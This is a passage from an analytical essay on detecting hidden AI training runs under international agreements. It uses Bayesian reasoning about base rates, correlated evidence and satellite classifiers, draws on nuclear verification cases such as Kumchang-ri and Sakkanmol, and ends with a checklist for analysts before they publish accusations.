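| 20 | 28% | 88% | 99% |

Low base rates also make chance resemblances more misleading. Suppose the search that led the IAEA to Al-Hasakah had covered 5,000 factories, including one secret plant. If one ordinary factory in 1,000 happened to have a similar layout, the search would have turned up about five innocent factories along with the real plant, and all six would have matched equally well.

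An analyst who starts with a tip about a particular site can begin with higher odds than 1 to 499. The higher odds already reflect the tip, so the analyst should not count it again as evidence.

### When the second test repeats the first

The 42 per cent figure assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the second test is a newspaper article based on the first analyst's report, it would repeat the report whether or not the alarm was true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance that the alarm is true stays at 3.7 per cent. Anyone who treated Alexandr Wang's claim about DeepSeek's chips as confirmation of Dylan Patel's earlier one may have counted the same evidence twice.

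Partial repetition is harder to notice. If two analysts study the same satellite image, an innocent building that misled the first is quite likely to mislead the second. Suppose the second analyst also flags 95 per cent of the guilty sites that the first flagged, and half of the innocent ones. The second opinion then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, and raises the chance that the alarm is true from 3.7 to about 7 per cent.

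Different instruments can share mistakes too. Suppose the 50 false alarms in the example are all cryptocurrency mines. A thermal image, a count of cooling units and an electricity record would each flag the same 50 buildings, because all three detect heavy power use. After three tests, all 50 false alarms would remain, and an alarm would still have about a 4 per cent chance of being true.

For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten are only partly right to call satellite images and power records independent. An operator who disguises a building may forget to disguise its electricity use, so one method can catch a site that the other misses. But neither method corrects the other's false alarms about mines and ordinary data centres, because these look suspicious in both.

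*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and argues that the strengths of some can cover the weaknesses of others. Customs data, financial records and whistleblowers are the most useful additions to images, because a mine would not normally buy thousands of AI chips, and an employee may know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowers could expose a project even if it were split across small sites that satellites would miss.

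Rewards might bring in more tips, though possibly less reliable ones. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Paying only for successful cases gives people less reason to make up a tip. Even so, an analyst would need to know how often past tips were false before assigning a likelihood ratio to a new one.

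### How many sites there really are

The example's figure of 1,000 candidates is realistic for large data centres a few years ago. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated with 70 per cent confidence that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres with a capacity above 10 MW. They started from the numbers big technology companies reported and checked the result against the industry's total electricity use. They expected to have missed some sites, especially in China. Only a small fraction of these data centres were likely to house a large group of AI chips.

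Newer counts are higher, though they measure slightly different things. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centres run by the largest cloud and internet companies alone at the end of 2025, with almost 800 more planned. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) counts 696 run by "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. These figures may overlap, and some of the sites may be smaller than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, so power use alone would not distinguish many of them from large AI sites.

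Two thousand candidates may therefore be a better guess today. If two of them hid a run, the same test would raise about 100 false alarms, and the chance that a flagged site had hidden a run would be just under 2 per cent.

Analysts could shorten the list by ruling out sites they already understand. Epoch AI has mapped 96 AI data centres totalling 15.1 GW of computing power. In November 2025 its map covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 30 and 79 per cent.

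The rest of the world's AI computing is missing from Epoch AI's map for ordinary reasons. Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI says that obscure sites and those under 100 MW are easy to miss. China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, according to a report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project that SpaceNews describes. A site's absence from the map is therefore very weak evidence that it is secret. If 96 of 1,000 ordinary sites are on the map and a secret one never would be, absence has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.904, or about 1.1.

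The number of hidden runs is much harder to estimate than the number of data centres. Pilz and Heim thought that governments or armed forces could in principle have concealed a lot of capacity, but found little evidence that they had. The supply of chips does limit how many secret data centres there could be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed an AI deal between the United States and China, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, that would leave about 300,000 untraced, enough for 30 secret sites with 10,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten's looser figure of a million untraced chips would allow 100 such sites. Both site totals are upper limits, because most untraced chips probably belong to small companies with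 nothing to hide.

### One classifier's results

Nobody can look closely at every large building in a country, so a search for secret sites would probably begin with software. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier meant to recognise data centres in satellite images. This work is the only open study behind the claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university's computing cluster. The misses suggest that small sites are difficult to recognise, but they can't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the classifier begins to work.

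The perfect score above 10 MW means little without the number of sites tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. If the classifier had recognised 10 out of 10, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 26 per cent; with 100 out of 100, the limit would be about 3 per cent. The operators were also not trying to hide these sites. Wasil and colleagues point out that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside a power station, or pump its heat into a large body of water.

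Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give the classifier's false-alarm rate, which matters most in a search. In a country with 100,000 large buildings, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 1,000 false alarms. If two of the buildings were secret AI sites, the classifier would need a likelihood ratio of about 50,000 to give a flagged building an even chance of being one. To reach that ratio, it could wrongly flag no more than about two buildings in the country.

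Even a correct classification would only show that a building is a data centre. The analyst would then have to find out whether its owner had concealed it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no comprehensive public list of data centres, so many unfamiliar ones would be unlisted without having been concealed.

Smaller forbidden runs are harder to find. Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. If two of 20,000 candidate sites hosted hidden runs, a site that failed three independent tests would have a 41 per cent chance of being one of them. That assumes the tests work as well on small sites as on large ones, which Clymer's results contradict.

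### Evidence that leaves the odds unchanged

The evidence in one public claim about a hidden AI project has a likelihood ratio close to 1. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a military complex in south-west Beijing could conceal a project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, has heavy security and shows signs of underground construction, but a large military headquarters would have these features anyway. The post adds that the site's military purpose would give an AI project plausible cover, which might explain a lack of evidence but isn't evidence of a project. Signs of power and cooling for hundreds of megawatts would be more informative, since a headquarters should need far less.

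The problem is worse when the site is a known AI data centre and its operator is accused of secretly training a forbidden model there. An outside image might show warm roofs and working cooling towers at 95 per cent of data centres with a forbidden training run. It would show the same at about 95 per cent of those doing lawful work, because the chips produce heat either way. Dividing one figure by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 499 however many such images analysts collect.

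The same image can be strong evidence in a different dispute. Scher and Thiergart suggest that infrared images could reveal working data centres because their temperature may hardly vary during the day. A steadily warm roof would be a good reason to suspect a supposedly empty warehouse, but everyone expects one at a known data centre.

Learning that a site has an unknown tenant doesn't help much either. Pilz and Heim wrote that developers typically use the same groups of chips for training and inference, and Epoch AI says that agreements to rent computing power at a particular site are often secret. An image can still help clear a known site if it shows that the hall was unfinished at the time, as at Ajman.

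This limitation matters because most AI computing takes place at known sites. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the AI Futures Project's proposal, say that about 99 per cent of it is in large data centres that countries could declare. If that is right, outside images are most useful for finding the other 1 per cent, and can show almost nothing about how operators use the large data centres.

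Nuclear analysts have a similar problem with images. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says the visible signs of weapons work are so subtle and varied that no automatic method can tell whether a site is making nuclear weapons. But inspectors can also swab sites for uranium particles, a test with a much higher likelihood ratio. Suppose swabs find highly enriched particles at 80 per cent of sites that have secretly produced such material, and at 0.1 per cent of other sites, perhaps because second-hand equipment brought them in. The likelihood ratio is then 800. If the starting odds of secret production were 1 to 499, one positive result would raise the probability to about 62 per cent, more than two positive results from the 95 per cent tests would.

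Some nuclear evidence travels beyond the site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, which has sensors for particles in the air and three kinds of sound and shock-wave detector. For a training run, the closest equivalent to these particles would be a trustworthy record made by the chips. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden run inside a data centre.

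### How sure to be before acting

A 4 per cent chance of a hidden run is far too low to justify an accusation, but it may be high enough to justify a question. The right standard depends on how much harm the step would do if the site is innocent, and how much good it would do if the alarm is true. A step is worth taking when:

Odds that the alarm is true > harm if it is false ÷ benefit if it is true

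The next table applies this rule to made-up values for harm and benefit, in arbitrary units. The last column shows how many of the example's independent tests would be enough.

| Step | Harm if the site is innocent | Benefit if the alarm is true | Chance needed | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator privately | 1 | 100 | 1% | One (3.7%) |
| Request an inspection | 25 | 100 | 20% | Two (42%) |
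| Accuse in public | 900 | 100 | 90% | Three (93%) |

A private question does an innocent operator little harm beyond the time it takes to answer. But it may warn a guilty one, so the analyst should ask for evidence that would be hard to invent afterwards and ask the operator to preserve its records. An inspection interrupts work and may expose secrets. A public accusation can damage a company or even start a war, as Paul Richards warned about nuclear tests, and a later correction may not undo the harm.

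Analysts can also demand too much certainty. One who insisted on being 90 per cent sure before taking any step would probably have ignored Kangson for years. David Albright talked privately with officials before he went public, which seems a sensible way to treat evidence that justifies asking questions but does not yet justify certainty.

A forbidden training run may leave much less time. Under the strictest proposed ban, a violation at a large site could be complete in three days, before an analyst could arrange a second satellite image and find a witness. In War on the Rocks, Mark Daley proposes several tests of an AI agreement, including whether its parties would detect a breach soon enough for the discovery to be useful. He also describes an arrangement in which the parties would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. That would make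 it harder for a government to demand less proof against a rival than against a friend.

People who think a hidden run could be catastrophic may object that the table sets the benefit of an inspection far too low. If the benefit is 10,000 instead of 100, the chance needed for an inspection falls from 20 per cent to 0.25 per cent, so inspectors should visit every flagged site after a single test. The chance needed for a public accusation would also fall, to about 8 per cent, but only if the accusation itself would stop the run. Where inspectors can get in, they can stop the run without anyone accusing the other 50 or so operators.

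### If inspections were cheap

False alarms do less harm when inspectors can settle them quickly. A test whose alarms are nearly always false can then still be a good way to decide where to send inspectors. In the worked example, visiting all 52 flagged sites would reach 1.9 of the 2 hidden runs on average, whereas visiting 52 sites at random would reach only 0.1.

The direct cost may be modest too. If an inspection idled 10,000 chips for a day, and each chip could otherwise earn $2 an hour, the operator would lose $480,000. Fifty-two such inspections would cost about $25 million, which is little compared with the price of a large data centre.

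But governments have rarely treated inspections as a minor burden. In the negotiations before the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, and the final treaty included none. A quota of seven would cover about one in seven of the example's flagged sites. Inspectors who chose among them at random would spend nearly all their visits on false alarms and have roughly a one in four chance of visiting a hidden run.

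Continuous monitoring takes even more effort. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recall in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every lorry that left. That is 390 person-years at one site. The inspectors were looking for missiles, which are easier to recognise than a forbidden calculation.

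An inspection may not settle whether an alarm is true. Inspectors who enter a suspected secret building can see whether it contains AI chips. In a known data centre they would expect to find chips, so without reliable records the inspection might hardly change the odds. The operator would then have revealed commercial secrets and still be under suspicion. A company could also report a competitor in the hope that an inspection would delay the competitor's work or expose its methods.

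False alarms also affect how people respond to the next alarm. Officials who visit 50 innocent sites and find two hidden runs may reasonably consider the effort worthwhile. But if they find nothing at the first 20 sites, which would happen more than a third of the time, they may stop before they reach either run.

An agreement could reduce the harm by making a visit cast less suspicion on a site. If inspectors added 52 randomly chosen sites to the 52 flagged ones without announcing which were which, outsiders would know only that a visited site had about a 2 per cent chance of hiding a run. Operators would have less reason to resent a visit, but inspectors would have to make twice as many.

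## Publishing, correcting and settling a claim

In November 2018 a Washington think tank published accurate satellite images of a North Korean missile base, and the *New York Times* reported that they suggested "a great deception". The newspaper's critics accepted the images but objected to the word "deception", because North Korea had never promised to give up the base.

### One word about a missile base

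The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) described Sakkanmol as an undeclared base for short-range missiles, 85 km north of the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Its analysts counted seven tunnel entrances, each 6 to 7 metres wide, behind banks of earth up to 20 metres high. They wrote that the base had changed little since Kim Jong Un came to power in 2011. They rejected a 1999 press report of underground launch pads there because no commercial image showed any. They also warned that some of their own information might prove incomplete or wrong.

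The *Times* went further, writing that North Korea had offered to dismantle one launch site while "continuing to make improvements at more than a dozen others". Leon Sigal, a former member of the newspaper's editorial board, replied in 38 North's *The New York Times' Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018) that the CSIS report did not support this claim and that the United States and North Korea had no agreement limiting missile deployments. According to The Hill's *Trump*, a spokesman for South Korea's president also said that North Korea had never promised to dismantle its missile bases. Sakkanmol was not much of a secret either. The Nation's *How 'The New York Times' Deceived the Public on North Korea* cites a South Korean newspaper, which reminded readers that South Korea's military had publicly traced a missile launch to the base in March 2016.

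The *Times* stood by its story, and CSIS's own wording gave it some support. CSIS used the word "undeclared", which suggests a duty to declare, and argued in its key findings that the dismantling of the launch site obscured the threat from bases like this one. In a later study, CSIS answered its critics by citing ten United Nations resolutions that ban North Korea from developing and testing ballistic missiles. Those resolutions are a good reason to call the missile programme illegal, but a country can break a ban without deceiving anyone.

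A commentary in InDepthNews advised analysts who give a reporter an exclusive to choose one who cares about informing the public. Analysts could also write the one-sentence summary themselves and place beside it a sentence on what the evidence does not show.

Claims about data centres need the same care. A site missing from Epoch AI's map is unmapped, but it is undeclared only if a rule required its owner to declare it, and secret only if someone tried to conceal it. Calling it a "hidden training run" is a stronger accusation still, because that is also a claim about what the chips were computing.

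### How sure the author is

Krawec's 2025 guide for the Federation of American Scientists recommends marking each finding with a word such as "possible", "probable" or "likely", and basing conclusions on features that a reader can see in the image, checked against other sources. At the Chinese reactor site, she writes that four thin stacks "could be" towers for handling argon gas and that a large building is "likely" the turbine hall, but she leaves open which building houses the steam generators. Every published image should carry its date, its source and an arrow pointing north. The date would matter most in an AI case, because an image taken a few months too early may show a hall with no roof.

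Krawec does not attach numbers to her words, so a reader can't tell whether "probable" is stronger than "likely". US intelligence agencies use both to mean a 55 to 80 per cent chance. An independent analyst could give the percentage instead.

Percentages also show how quickly confidence falls along a chain of inferences. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that a hall contains AI chips. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator trained a model there in the spring, and if so, a 40 per cent chance that the run exceeded the legal limit:

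0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18

The accusation has an 18 per cent chance of being true, although its first step is nearly certain. Under the illustrative standards worked out earlier, that would justify questioning the operator privately but not accusing it publicly. An analyst who publishes only "very likely an AI data centre" beside "hidden training run" will lead many readers to overestimate the chance that the accusation is true.

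A careful version of the claim separates what the analyst saw from what they inferred. It might read: "An image from 3 June shows seven large cooling towers. They could remove between 100 and 400 MW of heat. We think there is a 90 per cent chance that the hall contains AI chips, and an 18 per cent chance that its operator broke the limit this spring."

### How the disputed claims ended

The table lists the main disputed claims, including innocent explanations that turned out to be wrong.

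| Claim | Who raised it | Who challenged or caught it | Evidence | Time taken | What the author did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria built the Al-Hasakah factory for centrifuges | IAEA experts in private, the Associated Press in public | Krüger and Lewis | The engineer who built the mill | Two years from the IAEA's first suspicion, about a week from the AP story | AP reported the engineer's account; no retraction |
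| Myanmar's vessels were only for nuclear weapons | Kelley and Fowle, for an exile news organisation | Albright and Walrond | A metals expert's list of other uses | About a year | Apparently stood firm |
| Khushab II could run at over 1,000 MWt | The Institute | Cochran | Sizes of similar reactors, then the cooling towers | Two months to the rebuttal, two years to the revision | Revised |
| China might have 3,000 warheads | Karber | Kulacki, Lewis and Kristensen | The figure's origin and China's plutonium stock | Under four months | Revised the slides, kept the suggestion |
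| Iran was enriching uranium at Lavizan-3 | An exile group | Baxter, a blogger, Lewis and Krüger | Undisturbed ground, a photograph from a safe company, a visitor | Weeks | Stood firm |
| DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s | Alexandr Wang | SemiAnalysis | The difference between chip types | Eight days | No known retraction |
| Russia tested a bomb in August 1997 | Unnamed US officials | Independent seismologists | Location and strong S-waves | About three months | Retracted by the US government |
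| North Korea tested a bomb in May 2010 | De Geer | Schaff and colleagues, Kim and colleagues | Seismic records, still in dispute | Unsettled after 14 years | Revised the scenario, kept the claim |
| Kangson was probably a workshop | Heinonen | Lewis's colleagues and NK Pro | North Korea's own photographs | Nearly four years | No known retraction |
| China's missile silos were wind turbines | Some Chinese commentators | Korda and other analysts | Domes, spacing and the absence of towers | Weeks | No known retraction |
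| The building Israel bombed in Syria was not nuclear | The Syrian government | The IAEA | Uranium particles, then fuel rods and buried cooling equipment | Four years to a finding, almost 19 to the excavation | Assad's government never withdrew it |
| Syria had a nuclear plant at Qusayr | *Der Spiegel* | Blanford, then Albright and colleagues | A matching weapons store and a smuggling tunnel | Unsettled after almost 12 years | Apparently no retraction |
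| North Korea's missile bases were a "deception" | The *New York Times* | Sigal and South Korea's government | The text of the CSIS report | Days | Stood firm |
| North Korea was building a reactor at Kumchang-ri | US intelligence analysts, through a leak | US inspectors | Empty tunnels | Nine months | Retracted by the US government |

Only two of the fourteen claims were retracted, both by the US government. Three authors revised their claims, and the other nine either stood by theirs or left no known retraction. Unnamed officials had spread both of the retracted accusations, so no named person had to admit a mistake. The US government also had treaties or negotiations to protect. Governments are not generally quicker than others to admit mistakes, as Syria's government shows.

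Challenges came fastest when a critic could read a document or telephone somebody. The slowest had to wait for construction, for a government to publish photographs, or for inspectors to get in. These times are probably shorter than usual, because the table contains only claims that somebody challenged, which excludes any error nobody has noticed.

The critics usually came from outside the author's organisation and knew things the author didn't. Cochran knew the dimensions of old reactors, and Krüger knew how to find a supplier. An analyst could look for such a person before publishing. For a claim about a data centre, that might be a cooling engineer with no stake in the accusation.

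### A public list of changes

On 22 April 2026, Epoch AI delayed its timeline for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to its *Changelog* (2026), a dated list of changes to its data on AI sites. It had expected the site to reach 600 MW on 1 April. A post by Oracle, which operates the site, then implied that only 200 MW was working, or about 300 MW with cooling and other overheads. That matches two buildings at Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW each. Epoch AI moved the 600 MW milestone to late May and the expected opening of the seventh and eighth buildings from July to November.

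An analyst using the old timeline in mid-April would have thought Abilene had about twice as much power as it did. If they had accused OpenAI of an unreported training run there, their estimate of the run's size could have been too high by the same factor.

The entry for 10 April concerned Meta's Prometheus site. An industry expert told Epoch AI that five data centres there did not house the 129,000 H100s that Epoch AI had assigned to them, and that a tent-like building was not for AI. Epoch AI removed all six buildings and cut its estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Again, someone with direct knowledge corrected a mistake about what a building was for. The entry does not name the expert, so readers can't check the correction.

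Each entry gives the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. Few of the nuclear authors made their revisions so easy to follow. Karber changed his slides more than once, and Kulacki had to compare the versions to see what had changed. CSIS noted that it had modified one sentence of its Sakkanmol report "slightly for clarity" in June 2024, but it did not include the original wording.

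A public list also lets outsiders see how often an organisation is wrong and in which direction. It doesn't reach people who copied the earlier figure, so an author who has made an accusation should also write to the newspapers and officials who repeated it.

### Fake images and missing ones

Analysts can no longer assume that a satellite image shows a real scene. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images of an American radar in Qatar, the second showing it in ruins. Taipei Times (2026) reported that somebody had made the fake by using AI to alter a Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. The post drew more than 950,000 views.

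*Fact check* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, explains how investigators caught the forgery. The "before" image matched a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025, down to the position of every vehicle. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape. AAP FactCheck's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* adds that Google's detection tool found an invisible watermark showing that at least part of the image was made with Google's AI, though another company's software would not have left that watermark.

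The location and the damage in the image were false, but Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain. Genuine images showed damage there, so a hurried check might have seemed to confirm the fake. DW also examined an account that used the name and logo of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-image company. One of the account's pictures showed smoke rising over a real refinery in Qatar, but the plumes were almost identical copies.

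A forger could add a row of cooling towers to a warehouse in the same way. The simplest defence is to ignore copies on social media and get the original file from the company that owns the satellite, then order a picture of the same place from a second company. A guilty operator can also claim that a real image is fake. EDMO's *The First AI War* describes people dismissing authentic photographs as fakes during the 2025 conflict between Iran and Israel. An analyst can make that claim harder to sustain by publishing the image's catalogue number, so that anyone can order the same file.

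Genuine images also became scarcer. Planet Labs, a Californian company, photographs most of the world's land every day. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how the company restricted its images of the war. On 6 March 2026 it began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added Iran. On 4 April it indefinitely stopped releasing images of the region, and Shakil (2026) reported that the US government had asked every satellite company to do the same.

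The official concern was that Iran might use the images to choose targets. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would have addressed this, and he suspected the real reason was embarrassment over what the images revealed. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet had restored access. By November the U.S. government was asking for restrictions again, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

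The limits affect AI monitoring because the Gulf states are building large data centres. Khazna's unfinished hall in Ajman, whose opening date analysts checked against satellite images, lies in the area where Planet first delayed its pictures. Anyone checking in May 2026 whether builders had installed the cooling equipment would have needed another supplier. CJR found that the European company Airbus charged in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images remained available, but their 10-metre resolution is too coarse to show cooling fans.

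*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how *Washington Post* reporters got around the restrictions. Iranian media had published satellite pictures of damaged American bases, and Iran had good reason to fake them. The reporters worked out the locations shown in 128 of the pictures and checked 109 against images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite system. These images were blurred, but clear enough to show that something had changed at the right place and time. The reporters documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment. An analyst who received leaked photographs of a secret data centre could use the same method to check the building's outline and date, but not the chips inside.

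American satellite companies operate under licences that let the US government order them to withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used that power, because companies have withheld images when asked. If it accused someone of hiding a training run, it might therefore influence which images independent analysts could use to check the accusation.

### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

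Some disputes can be settled only by inspecting the site. In 1998 American intelligence analysts suspected that North Korea was building a reactor, or a plant to extract plutonium, under a mountain at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni). If they were right, the country was breaking the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which it froze its known plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. The *New York Times* revealed the suspicion on 17 August. The *Los Angeles Times* reported analysts' estimate of the workforce in *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*.

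Most of the evidence came from overhead imagery. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists tunnels, dams and a pipeline that might have supplied cooling water, and a military construction crew that had also built the Yongbyon nuclear centre. The excavation was large enough for a reactor, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni*. An opposition politician in Seoul said that the site would probably include reactors, and that North Korea would soon be able to make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

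American agencies disagreed about whether the site was nuclear. CNN (2013) published an account by Mike Chinoy, who had interviewed former officials for a book on the North Korean crisis. Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, told Chinoy that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, was "adamant" that it was. The CIA was more sceptical. One official could see innocent explanations for nearly everything. Another recalled that the agency's analysts dropped more of their caveats the more senior their audience was. Accounts from the time are less clear. A source quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998) believed that the same agency's experts leaned towards a purpose unrelated to the nuclear programme.

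North Korea builds so much underground that a tunnel was weak evidence of a reactor. Quinones made this point in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, drawing on his own visits, and urged the United States to demand an inspection before reaching a conclusion.

North Korea first asked for $300 million in return for access, and the two sides reached an agreement on 16 March 1999. Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May. According to the State Department's account, in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex and crossed it several times by routes they had planned themselves. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant and that its size and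 layout were unsuitable for a reactor, but that North Korea could convert it with substantial work.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that satellites had detected more vehicles at the site before the visit, which led sceptics to suspect that North Korea had removed equipment. The State Department's spokesman pointed out that the tunnels were at too early a stage for anyone to have brought in nuclear equipment. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Text* (2000). North Korea's purpose for the tunnels remains unknown.

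What the United States gave in return for the visit is still disputed. *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes a project announced with the access deal. The United States gave 100,000 tonnes of food, and a group of charities supplied 1,000 tonnes of seed potatoes. The Secretary of State denied that this was compensation, but North Korean officials saw it as given in return for the inspection. Congress's researchers thought the deal had promised at least 500,000 tonnes of food.

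NTI gives a figure of 600,000 tonnes, worth about $300 million, the same amount North Korea first demanded. That figure probably includes aid the country would have received anyway, because the Arms Control Association gives 600,000 tonnes as the total American food aid for 1999, up from 500,000 the year before. At NTI's implied price of $500 a tonne, the 100,000 tonnes in the project were worth about $50 million. The first potato harvest was about 3,000 tonnes, when 8,400 or more had been possible.

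The episode also damaged trust. Gary Samore, a White House adviser who had pressed for the government to treat the site as a serious issue, told Chinoy it was the "biggest mistake" of his career as a civil servant. Even so, providing $50 million of food was better than losing an agreement that was holding back a plutonium programme, and the visit settled a question that more satellite images could not have settled.

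The first inspection at Kumchang-ri came nine months after the leak. That delay was acceptable because nobody could have hidden a finished reactor in unfinished tunnels. An AI operator, however, could remove its servers before inspectors arrived. Ten thousand chips fit into about 1,250 servers, which one or two dozen lorries could carry away. If inspectors then found a finished hall with power and cooling but no servers, they would learn that it could have hosted a training run, but not whether it had.

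### Who could enter a data centre

No international body can send inspectors into a data centre to look for a forbidden training run. The team at Kumchang-ri worked for the US government, not the IAEA, under a deal made for that one site. The United States and China could arrange a visit to a data centre in the same way, but they would have to negotiate the terms each time, while the evidence grew older.

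Recent proposals would settle the terms in advance. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for challenge inspections and whistleblower protection. The AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal assumes that nearly all AI computing is in data centres that countries could declare. If so, routine monitoring would cover most of it, and challenge inspections would mainly be for the rest.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how hard such visits are to design. Any member can request a challenge inspection in another member country, though no government did so in the convention's first 28 years. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and then has up to 108 hours to let it inside the site. That adds up to five days, while someone with 10,000 H100-equivalents could break the strictest proposed AI ban in three days. The convention also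 allows the host to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets at a chemical plant, but it could hide what inspectors came to see at a data centre.

An employee may be able to report a hidden run before an inspector could reach it. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes among their main verification methods. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires those companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's AI Office opened its own reporting channel the same year. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the country.

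These channels don't protect everyone. SB 53's specific protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an electrician who installed servers in an unlisted hall might have to rely on more general laws. An employee of a secret government project may have nobody safe to tell.

Trade secret law is another obstacle. American law protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. The same protection does not cover sending the secret to an independent analyst. If no law limits training runs, there may be no breach to report. An analyst who receives leaked documents should therefore suggest that the source speak to a lawyer, and be careful about publishing details that identify the source.

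Defamation law matters more for AI than it did in most of the nuclear cases. Those claims were mainly about governments, which generally can't sue for defamation in the United States or England. A claim about a hidden training run would usually name a company, which can sue. In the United States, a company that counts as a public figure must prove that the author knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. In England, the company must show serious financial loss, but the burden then falls largely on the author to prove the claim true or show a reasonable belief that publishing it was in the public interest. Authors who set out their evidence, ask the company for its side and say how sure they are will be in a better position in either country. The threat of a lawsuit may still deter a small organisation from publishing a sound claim.

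For an AI equivalent of the IAEA to work, countries would first have to declare their chips and large training jobs, as they now declare nuclear material. Inspectors could then check what they found against those declarations.

For now, an analyst with a serious suspicion has to work through existing authorities. A local permit office may know what equipment a site has, as in Memphis, and customs officers may know who imported the chips. The operator could also invite an auditor whom both sides trust. A refusal wouldn't prove guilt, because companies have ordinary reasons to keep strangers away from their machines.

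### Before publishing a claim of a hidden training run

1. Write the accusation in one sentence that names the site, the dates, the size of the run and the rule it broke. If no rule applied, don't call the run hidden.
2. Get the original satellite images from the company that took them, and check them against images from a second company.
3. Trace every figure to the person who first stated it, and count repeated claims once.
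4. Calculate the size of the run with the lowest plausible values as well as the best ones. If the low result is within the legal limit, say so.
5. List what an ordinary cloud business or a cryptocurrency mine would look like at the same site, and look for evidence that would be different.
6. Estimate the chance that the whole accusation is true, including how rare hidden runs are likely to be.
7. Show the draft to an engineer who has no stake in the claim and to a defamation lawyer.
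8. Ask the operator for an explanation and for records that would be hard to invent afterwards. Set a deadline, and ask the operator to preserve the records. If an inspection is possible, request it before accusing anyone in public.
9. Publish the images, their dates and the calculations, with the percentage in the first paragraph, and say what evidence would prove the claim wrong.
10. Keep a dated list of changes. If the claim fails, withdraw it as prominently as you made it, and tell everyone who repeated it.
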